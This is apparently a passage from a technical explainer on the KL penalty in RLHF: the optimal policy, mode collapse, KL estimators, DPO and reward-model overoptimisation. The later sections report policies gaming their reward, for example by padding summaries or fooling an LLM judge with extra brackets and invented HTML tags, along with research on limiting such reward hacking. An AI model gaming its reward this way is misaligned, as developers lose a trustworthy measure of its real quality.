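J(π) = sum of π(y) × r(y) − β × sum of π(y) × ln [π(y) / π_ref(y)].

Since r(y) equals β × ln exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β × sum of π(y) × ln [π(y) / (π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β))].

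This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1. Call their sum Z and divide each of them by it. The result is a proper probability distribution,

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the unique best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same short proof and notes that it has long been known in control theory. Adding a constant to every reward leaves π* unchanged, because it multiplies Z and every term in Z by the same factor. This suits a learned reward, where only the differences between rewards matter.

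Nobody can calculate π* directly for a real language model, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had a version of GPT-2 write 24-token continuations from a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10¹¹³ continuations. Reinforcement learning avoids computing this sum by sampling answers and moving the policy towards π* in small steps.

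### Three answers to one prompt

Suppose the reference policy can give only three answers to the moon-landing prompt. It gives a dry one with probability 0.70, a plain one with 0.25 and a vivid one with 0.05. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2.

At β = 1, the three terms are 0.70 × e⁰ = 0.700, 0.25 × e¹ = 0.680 and 0.05 × e² = 0.369. Dividing each by their sum, 1.749, gives the new probabilities. At β = 0.25, the exponents are 0, 4 and 8, so the terms are 0.70, 13.65 and 149.05.

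| Policy | Dry | Plain | Vivid | Average reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Optimum at β = 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.084 | 0.912 | 1.91 | 2.54 |
| Optimum with no penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

At β = 1, a policy that always gave the vivid answer would score 2.00 − 3.00 = −1.00, which is worse than both the unchanged reference policy (0.35) and the optimal policy (0.56). At β = 0.25, the same policy would score 1.25 and the optimal policy 1.27, so the penalty hardly discourages dropping the other two answers.

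If the reference policy gives a fourth answer zero probability, the optimum does too, whatever the answer's reward, because zero times any factor is zero. Real language models give every sequence of tokens at least a tiny probability, so this rarely applies exactly. But an answer with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ won't turn up in any practical number of samples, and training can't reward an answer that the policy never produces.

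### The reference policy as a prior

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula for π* as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, the belief before seeing any evidence. The factor exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior, the belief after seeing the evidence.

In their example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. Suppose the reference policy replies with a joke 80% of the time and a plain sentence 20% of the time. The joke has a 50% chance of being inoffensive, and the plain sentence is certain to be. At β = 1, the best policy weights each reply by its reference probability times its chance of being inoffensive. This gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for the joke and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for the plain sentence, so the best policy tells the joke two-thirds of the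 time. By Bayes' rule, this is also the probability that a reply from the reference policy was the joke, given that it was inoffensive.

The match is exact only at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the formula raises the joke's 50% to the tenth power, as if ten independent observations had each given the same evidence, and the joke's share drops to 0.4%. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) restates the result and notes that a strong penalty makes the update modest. The Bayesian reading therefore explains the penalty's form better than its size, and Korbak and colleagues concede that it gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

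Their main argument is that, without a KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on several if they tie. This would be true even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training had tried every possible answer. They call this outcome distribution collapse and cite earlier studies in which training on reward alone made text less fluent and less varied, in tasks from translation to story writing.

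Korbak and colleagues accept that there is a case for giving a translator only the best translation, but they argue that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is. The previous section's examples of overconfident answers support their argument. They conclude that developers should first decide which distribution of answers they want, then choose a method for reaching it. One method is reinforcement learning, and another is to leave the model unchanged and discard unacceptable answers as it writes them.

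### Why answers become more alike

Korbak and colleagues also credit the penalty with keeping the original model's fluency and diversity. But Kirk and colleagues later found that RLHF made summaries much less varied even with a penalty. The formula for π* shows how that can happen. For any two answers a and b, Z cancels, which leaves

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] × exp([r(a) − r(b)] / β).

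In the moon-landing example, the reference policy gives the vivid answer one-fourteenth as often as the dry one. The best policy gives the vivid answer about half as often as the dry one at β = 1, and 213 times as often at β = 0.25.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio to argue that lost variety is often a correct solution to the problem that developers pose. At β = 0.001, which the paper describes as common, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by e¹⁰⁰, or more than 10⁴³. If the reward came from a reward model like InstructGPT's, a gap of 0.1 would mean that labellers prefer the higher-scoring answer only about 52.5% of the time, but training would make the model choose it over the other answer almost every time.

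When two answers have the same reward, the exponential equals 1, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the base model, whatever the value of β. This is the usual case in RLVR, where every correct answer gets one point. Suppose a maths problem has two valid solutions, and the base model finds the first 30% of the time and the second 1% of the time. The best policy stops giving wrong answers but still gives the first solution 30 times as often as the second, and lowering β doesn't change that ratio.

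A larger β always brings the best policy closer to the reference, with all its variety. The penalty therefore doesn't cause the collapse, although the paper's title suggests it does. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure to collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty opposes. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that every answer keeps some probability if the reference policy gives it some. That probability can still be tiny, as in the moon-landing example, where the dry answer would have a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁶ at β = 0.01.

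GX-Chen and colleagues tested their account by training Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the base model already favoured.

The result goes beyond what their formula predicts. With equal rewards, the best policy keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so it shouldn't drop either number, let alone settle on the less likely one. Chance during training probably caused the rest of the collapse. If the base model picked 1 in, say, 70% of its valid answers, always answering 1 would add only ln(1/0.7) = 0.36 nats of KL divergence. At β = 0.001, that is a penalty of 0.0004 points of reward, far too little to reverse the drift. So the usual settings seem to cause collapse both by defining an optimum with little variety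 and by doing little to prevent accidental losses of variety during training.

### Changing the reward to keep more answers

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that all good answers become equally likely at the optimum. The developer sets a threshold for what counts as good. Among the good answers in a batch, the algorithm picks the one that the reference policy finds most likely and calls it the anchor, z. Every other good answer y then gets the reward

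r(z) + β × ln [π_ref(z) / π_ref(y)].

The bonus exactly offsets the reference policy's preference for the anchor. Suppose any moon-landing answer with a reward of at least 1 counts as good. The plain answer becomes the anchor, and at β = 0.25 the vivid answer's reward changes from 2 to 1 + 0.25 × ln 5 = 1.40. The best policy then gives the plain and vivid answers 48.8% of the time each and the dry one 2.5% of the time.

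The vivid answer loses reward here even though the reward model scores it highest. MARA ignores differences in reward above the threshold. That makes sense when the differences are mostly noise or when all correct answers score the same, but it loses information when the differences are real.

On the task with 1s and 2s, many MARA runs produced both numbers about equally often and still learned the required format. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B to answer creative questions and scored its answers with a reward model that wasn't used in training. With MARA, the model scored 1.45 and gave 4.14 distinct kinds of answer per question, compared with 1.28 and 3.88 for the same algorithm without MARA. The difference in distinct kinds of answer is smaller than the margin of error, and a measure of variety in meaning did not improve.

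In drug design, where a model proposes molecules and a simulation scores them, MARA found 4–12% more high-scoring molecules on average than the standard method. However, the molecules were not consistently more varied in structure. MARA clearly works on the toy task, but there is still little evidence that it increases variety in realistic tasks.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a different fix, which divides each outcome's reward by the probability that the policy produces it. Rare outcomes then get a larger reward, and the KL penalty only has to keep the policy near the reference.

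### Forward and reverse KL

Researchers call RLHF's usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), the reverse KL. It mainly penalizes the policy for giving answers that are unlikely under the reference policy, and it becomes infinite if the policy gives an answer that the reference never gives. The forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), penalizes the policy for dropping answers that the reference gives, and it becomes infinite if the policy never gives one of them.

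Textbooks describe minimising the reverse KL as "mode-seeking" and minimising the forward KL as "mass-covering". *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) accordingly attributes lost variety to the reverse KL and treats the forward KL as the ideal. GX-Chen and colleagues disagree, because the textbook picture comes from fitting a simple shape, such as a single bell curve, to a distribution with two peaks. The curve can't match both peaks, so the direction of the KL determines whether it settles on one or spreads across both. A language model is flexible enough to match both peaks, and when it does, both divergences are zero.

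They also show that a forward penalty leads to a different optimum, β × π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where Λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the moon-landing prompt, the two penalties give:

| Penalty | β | Dry (reward 0) | Plain (reward 1) | Vivid (reward 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Forward KL | 1 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Reverse KL | 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.084 | 0.912 |
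| Forward KL | 0.25 | 0.087 | 0.062 | 0.851 |

Lowering β from 1 to 0.25 matters much more than switching the direction of the KL penalty. At the lower β, the forward penalty does preserve the dry answer, but that answer is the worst of the three, and it ends up more common than the plain one. It isn't clear that this kind of variety is worth having. This may explain why the reverse KL worked better for training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026). The paper suggests that the forward KL kept the model's answers too random for maths.

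*Beyond Mode Collapse* could still be right about real training runs, which usually stop before they reach the optimal policy. During training, a policy may concentrate on one good answer and never find the others. GX-Chen and colleagues' argument rules out the reverse KL as the cause of this concentration only if training gets close to the optimal policy.

### Setting the penalty in practice

The penalty is older than RLHF for chatbots. Jaques and colleagues used it in 2017 to tune sequence-generating models with rewards based on music theory, and in 2019 they applied it to dialogue. Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI then combined it with a reward model trained on human comparisons, and InstructGPT later used the same set-up.

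"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" used the KL penalty to keep the policy's answers varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model had been trained. When the model continued a story in a cheerful or descriptive style, the penalty was also meant to keep the text coherent and on topic, since the labellers judged only the style. When the researchers let the policy move further from the original model, it earned more reward but wrote less natural text.

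Instead of computing the whole divergence, the training program subtracts

β × ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

from the reward of each sampled answer. An answer's probability is a product over its tokens, so this logarithm is a sum with one term per token. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference gives it 0.2, the token adds ln 3 = 1.10 nats. If the policy gives the next token 0.4 and the reference gives it 0.5, that token subtracts 0.22. Some answers therefore earn a bonus, but the average over the policy's answers can't fall below zero. Charging the penalty token by token also tells the algorithm where in the answer the policy departed from the reference.

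A fixed β doesn't fix the distance. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at very different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments, they therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted β after every batch:

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × e), where e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2.

With a target of 8 nats and a measured divergence of 8.8, e is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 12 nats, e would be 0.5, but the limit reduces it to 0.2 and β rises by 2%. At this maximum rate, β takes about 35 batches to double, so the controller corrects gradual drift better than sudden jumps.

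Published values of β vary widely. GX-Chen and colleagues tried 0.001 to 0.1 on their number task, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) used 0.005 to 1. These values are hard to compare without knowing the scale of the reward, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Ziegler and colleagues made β easier to interpret by rescaling their rewards to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the original model's answers. Some recent recipes for reasoning models leave out the penalty.

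### Estimating the divergence from samples

Training programs estimate the KL divergence from sampled answers, and the estimator matters more than one might expect. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy. John Schulman, who also led the work on PPO, described two common estimators in a 2020 blog post:

K1 = −ln ρ

K3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ

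Ziegler and colleagues use K1 as their penalty. K1 and K3 both equal the true KL divergence on average, but K3 is never negative and usually varies less. Suppose the reference policy gives a short answer half the time and a long answer half the time, while the policy being trained gives the short one 55% of the time. The true divergence is 0.0050 nats. For a single sample, K1 is 0.095 if the answer is short and −0.105 if it is long, while K3 is 0.0044 or 0.0058.

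K3 is often the better choice for measuring the divergence. But training requires the gradient, which is the direction to move the weights in, and a good estimate of the divergence can still produce a bad gradient. Changing the weights changes the average penalty both by changing each answer's own penalty and by making the policy give some answers more often and others less. A program that adds the estimate to the reward accounts only for the change in how often answers appear, while one that adds it directly to the loss accounts only for the change in each answer's penalty.

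With K1, the changes in the answers' own penalties average out to zero. K1 in the reward therefore gives the correct gradient, and K1 in the loss amounts to no penalty at all, only added noise. With K3, both effects matter, so either placement alone gives the wrong gradient. Tang and Munos had already pointed out such errors in 2025. Shah and colleagues tested all four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics:

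| Estimator | Added to | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
| K3 | Reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | Loss | That of the forward KL for each token | Stable |

An example with a larger gap between the policies suggests why K3 in the reward is so harmful. If the policy chooses the short answer 90% of the time and the reference 50%, K3 gives the short answer a penalty of 0.14 and the long one a penalty of 2.39. The policy already chooses the long answer less often than the reference does, and the larger penalty makes it choose that answer even less often. K1 gives the short answer a penalty of 0.59 and the long one a bonus of 1.61, which pushes the policy back towards the reference.

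Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, uses K3 in the loss. Developers who thought they were using a reverse KL penalty have therefore been using something closer to a forward one. Training still worked, but Shah and colleagues got better results with K1 in the reward. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which it hadn't trained on. Llama gained more on mathematics (16%) than on the science questions (4%).

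Part of that advantage may come from a weaker effective penalty. Lower values of β gave higher scores with both methods, and the same β penalizes more strongly in one than in the other. In the 90% example, K3 in the loss pulls the policy back about twice as hard as the correct gradient. Comparing runs that end at the same distance from the reference would separate the effect of a better gradient from that of a weaker penalty.

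The correct gradient also depends on sampling answers from the current policy. Large training runs often save time by using answers from a slightly older version, in which case none of the four combinations gives exactly the right gradient. Shah and colleagues found that two of them, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss, still helped. At β = 0.005, each kept training stable in cases where training became unstable without a penalty.

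### The same optimum without reinforcement learning

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the formula for π* in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives r(y) = β ln [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β ln Z. The loss for training a reward model depends only on the difference between two answers' rewards, so β ln Z cancels. DPO puts the policy's own log ratios in place of the rewards and minimises the average of

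−ln σ(β ln [π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)] − β ln [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]).

DPO trains the model on a fixed set of human comparisons, without sampling from the policy. The reference policy and β have the same roles as in RLHF. RLHF and DPO share an optimum in theory, but with limited data and training they can produce quite different models.

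## Does the KL penalty stop a model from exploiting its reward?

The KL penalty stops a model from exploiting its reward only up to a point. It keeps the policy close to the reference policy, where the reward model is fairly accurate, but it doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes. When researchers at OpenAI varied the penalty's strength, a stronger penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping training earlier. Newer methods have outperformed the KL penalty in tests on models with up to 3 billion parameters.

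### Why a learned reward fails far from its data

A reward model learns from comparisons between answers that earlier models wrote, so its scores are most reliable for similar answers. Suppose the better summaries in those comparisons were usually a little longer because they left out less. The reward model may learn that length is good in itself. That rule works well for summaries of ordinary length, but a policy can score higher by writing more, until its summaries are longer than any the labellers compared. This is an example of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In RLHF, researchers call the result overoptimisation.

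Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, found a bias of this kind. They trained reward models on human comparisons of Reddit post summaries. On news summaries, a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labellers agreed with each other (66.9%). But when labellers improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the shorter version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

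"Learning to summarize from human feedback" tested how far policies could be optimised against an early version of its reward model, using a range of KL penalty coefficients. Labellers compared the policies' summaries with ones that people had written. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With weaker penalties, the reward model overestimated how good labellers would find the summaries, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. One of these policies had a KL divergence of about 250 nats from the SFT model.

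Optimising ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, had a similar effect, but quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level. The learned reward was therefore still the better target.

The results for different penalties show that a strong enough penalty can prevent overoptimisation, but not whether it works any better than training for less time.

### Measuring overoptimisation

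Tracking true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Next, they optimised a policy's answers against a proxy and scored them with the gold model. The experiment defined the gold score as true quality, so they could measure true quality as often as they liked.

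They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, with no KL penalty except in a separate test. The other was best-of-n, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one. Best-of-n changes no weights, but it does change how likely each answer is. Its KL divergence from the original policy is

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive this, let u be the share of the original policy's answers that score below a given answer. Best-of-n makes that answer n × u^(n−1) times as likely. The divergence is the average of this ratio's logarithm, ln n + (n − 1) ln u, over the winning answers, for which ln u averages −1/n. For n = 16, the divergence is 2.7726 − 0.9375, or about 1.84 nats. Choosing from 60,000 answers raises it to only about 10 nats.

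One riddle from the experiments shows what overoptimisation can look like. Gao and colleagues asked what is full of holes but still holds water, and used a proxy with 12 million parameters to choose the best answer. From 10 answers it chose "A sponge", and from 100 it chose a tornado. The proxy scored the tornado far higher than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23), while the gold model scored it far lower (−0.34 against 0.48). From 30,000 answers the proxy chose a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge. The gold model makes mistakes too, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up misses any gap between the labels and what people really want. Overoptimisation is much clearer in averages over many questions than in any single one.

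### Why researchers use the square root of KL

Gao and colleagues plotted their scores against d = √KL. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had already found that the learned reward rises roughly in a straight line with √KL during RLHF. A simple case helps explain this. Suppose the rewards of the reference policy's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The best policy under a penalty with coefficient β multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β). That raises the average reward by s²/β and costs s²/(2β²) nats. Eliminating β gives

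gain in reward = s × √(2 × KL).

Doubling the gain therefore takes four times the divergence. At 1.84 nats, no policy could gain more than 1.92 standard deviations, and best-of-16 comes close to that limit with a gain of 1.77.

The gold score doesn't keep rising like this. Setting the original policy's score to zero, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit the gold score well:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

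Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here, α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is not the coefficient of the KL penalty. Broadly, α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β reflects how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. The second formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinite slope.

The best-of-n curve has a slope of α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives the highest score as α/(2β), but that is the distance at which it occurs.) At twice the peak distance, or four times the KL divergence, the whole improvement is gone. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

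Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. It then accurately predicted their results up to n = 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted to all the data.

### What makes a reward harder to exploit

Larger proxies were harder to exploit. With reinforcement learning, α could stay the same for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. A small change in β can greatly change where the gold score peaks and how high it gets. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score would peak at 1.36 when the KL distance is 7.4 nats. Lowering β to 0.4 would raise the peak to 1.79 and move it to 20.1 nats.

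More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Training on four times as many new comparisons improved the results, but training on the same comparisons four times did not.

The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. This is some evidence against the idea that the largest GPT-3 lost the most on public tests because it was much bigger than its reward model, but Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes.

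Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Correcting for the length of answers didn't fix the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

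### Is the penalty better than stopping early?

In a separate test, Gao and colleagues ran PPO with several KL penalty coefficients. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence. A run with no penalty had the same gold score at that divergence, so stopping it there would have given the same result.

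The KL penalty raised the proxy score at any given divergence, which makes sense because it pushes the policy to gain more reward per nat of divergence. But the answers were not measurably better, so the proxy score became a more misleading measure of their quality.

Developers also can't use the KL divergence to decide when to stop optimizing. Reinforcement learning reaches its peak quality at a much higher divergence than best-of-n does, so a safe limit for one method may not be safe for the other. Some changes in wording increase the divergence without affecting quality, and a small, targeted change can affect quality a great deal.

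Gao and colleagues warn that their result on the penalty may be particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits how fast a policy changes, so it restrained the policy somewhat even in their runs without a KL penalty. They don't know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty.

### When a tiny divergence is enough

In these experiments, the penalty at least slows the model's exploitation of its reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that it can fail to do even this if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. An error is the difference between the learned reward and the true quality of an answer. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

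Suppose a policy matches the reference policy, except that it raises the total probability of answers with a reward above some threshold t to 10/t. This adds at least about 10 points to the average reward. The KL penalty depends on how likely the reference policy was to give such answers, which in the table is 1/t³ for the heavy tail and e^(−t) for the light one.

| Threshold t | New share of answers above t | KL with heavy tail (nats) | KL with light tail (nats) |
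|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 9.99 |

With the light tail, gaining the extra reward always requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats. With the heavy tail, the required divergence falls towards zero as the threshold rises, so the extra reward can outweigh the penalty even with a very large coefficient.

If true quality has a light tail, a small divergence can't move its average far. For normally distributed quality, the square-root formula limits the gain at 0.02 nats to 0.2 standard deviations. The policy earns a huge reward but is hardly better than the model it started from, an outcome Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

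The outlook is much better if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. The learned reward is quality plus error, so exp(r/β) splits into one factor for quality and another for error. With normally distributed errors, for example, weakening the penalty raises quality as much as it would with a perfect reward, but the KL divergence is larger.

Light tails aren't enough without independence. In an example by Kwa and colleagues, quality has a standard deviation of 1. The reward is exact for unusually good or bad answers, but for those within one standard deviation of the average, it has errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest rewards then go mostly to ordinary answers with lucky errors. However hard one selects for reward, average quality levels off at 1 instead of continuing to rise. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the better of the ordinary answers still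 need less luck.)

The theorem shows that catastrophic policies exist, but not that training would find them. The reference policy in the table gives an answer above the 10,000 threshold once in 10¹² samples, so training would be very unlikely to come across one. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to increase both reward and divergence, which leaves room for real improvement. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some experiments. Once a policy is at the target, training can still raise its reward by making rare exploits more extreme while its other answers get worse.

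A bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but it isn't suitable for every task. A model that trades shares, for example, needs to account for very large gains and losses.

### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normally distributed, and so did the smaller model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences. The distribution of Starling's scores for random sequences was ambiguous.

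They also used an attack algorithm to search for text that Starling overrates. The highest-scoring sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain only about 0.02 points of reward. This is the opposite of catastrophic Goodhart, in which a policy gets a large reward with almost no KL divergence.

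The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and light-tailed rewards suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. But if they are, something else must explain the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depend on quality, because features that earn undeserved reward can also make an answer worse. For example, padding a summary can make it worse but raise its reward if the reward model scores longer summaries higher. When errors depend on quality in this way, weakening the penalty can lower quality even though the rewards have no extreme values.

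### Reference resets and gradient regularisation

Some newer methods try to keep the policy where its reward is accurate without keeping it close to the model it started from. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared two of these methods with the usual KL penalty.

A reference reset replaces the reference policy with the current one at regular intervals. In theory, this is the same as using a weaker penalty. Each round multiplies an answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), so three rounds give exp(3r/β), which a single round would give with β/3. But Ackermann and colleagues got very different results when they trained models to summarise Reddit posts. A larger reward model served as the gold model, and the table shows how often it preferred the trained model's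 summary to the reference summary:

| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, the researchers also tried a range of fixed penalties, and none worked as well as the resets. The benefit must come from the path training takes, since the theoretical optimum is the same. This finding also suggests that Gao and colleagues' result doesn't hold for every method, because two policies at the same divergence can differ in quality.

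Ackermann and colleagues attribute the benefit to the shape of the reward around the policy. After the reward levelled off in each round, the policy moved to a flatter region, where small changes to its weights hardly affect the reward. The reward model was more accurate there. At a sharp peak, the reward is more likely to be wrong. For example, if a few extra brackets greatly raise an answer's score, the reward model has probably made a mistake.

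Gradient regularisation favours flat regions directly, by subtracting a multiple of the gradient's squared length from the objective. This discourages the policy from settling where the reward changes steeply. It requires a second gradient calculation, which adds little to the total time. In one experiment, each update took 0.15 seconds instead of 0.06, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

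The researchers tested it on Qwen2.5 models with three kinds of reward. The first group of rows shows how often a judge preferred the model's answer to a reference answer, and the others show accuracy on GSM8K:

| Source of reward | Parameters | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Reward model | 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
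| Reward model | 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Language model as judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model as judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Rule-based check | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule-based check | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The KL penalty made the biggest difference when a language model judged the answers. Without regularisation, the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. The judge was given the correct answer, but policies learned to fool it with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. With a rule-based check, which is much harder to fool, the penalty didn't help, and the smaller model scored 8 points lower with it.

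With a learned reward model, the penalty added 4 to 9 points even though the researchers stopped runs early based on their win rates. A penalty that acted only as a form of early stopping would probably have added less. One possible reason is that their algorithm made a single update per batch and so lacked PPO's limit on policy changes, which made the penalty more important for limiting them.

Gradient regularisation did best in every row, but GPT-4.1 nano both supplied the preferences for the reward models and judged the results, so the first three rows don't show what people would prefer. Reference resets did slightly better than gradient regularisation in the run with the most accurate reward model. Gradient regularisation could also backfire if a reward has a broad, flat region of bad answers with high scores. Ackermann and colleagues saw no such region in their experiments but advise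 checking for one in new settings.

### Planning for errors in the reward

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that the rewards are wrong by at most a certain amount. They then look for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the furthest it could fall short of the best policy for the true rewards.

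If the rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for the three moon-landing answers could be wrong by 2 points in total, a policy that always gives the vivid answer could have a regret of 1 point. This would happen, for example, if the plain answer were really worth 3. Giving the vivid answer 75% of the time and the plain one 25% reduces the worst-case regret to 0.75 points, the lowest possible. This calculation doesn't use the reference policy.

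For a real language model, Wang and colleagues approximate the method by adding a bonus to the rewards of sampled answers. They allow for larger errors in the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point, so they treat a higher KL divergence as a sign that the reward may be less reliable rather than penalizing it directly.

They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on a small reward model and tracked its quality with a larger one, which gave the gold score. At its peak, the method improved the gold score by 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, averaged over five runs. Planning for the lowest possible reward instead of the largest regret improved it by only 0.79, because it made the policy too cautious. Averaging several reward models improved it by 0.94.

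These results don't show that the method beats a KL penalty, because the training objectives didn't include one. Wang and colleagues also tuned their method using a stronger reward model, which a developer may not have. The gold score could still fall when a policy moved too far, so the method doesn't eliminate overoptimisation.

### Limiting the damage or repairing the reward

Wang and colleagues object that keeping a policy near its reference can block real improvements and doesn't specify what the policy should optimize. If a reward model overrates long answers, a KL penalty limits how much longer the policy's answers become, but the reward model still overrates them. The penalty for moving a given distance from the reference is the same whether the move makes the policy better or worse.

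That criticism is fair, but it also applies to some of the alternatives. Gradient regularisation steers the policy away from some of the reward's errors without correcting them, and planning for errors doesn't reveal what people prefer. To correct the reward, developers need better information, such as new human comparisons of the policy's current answers.

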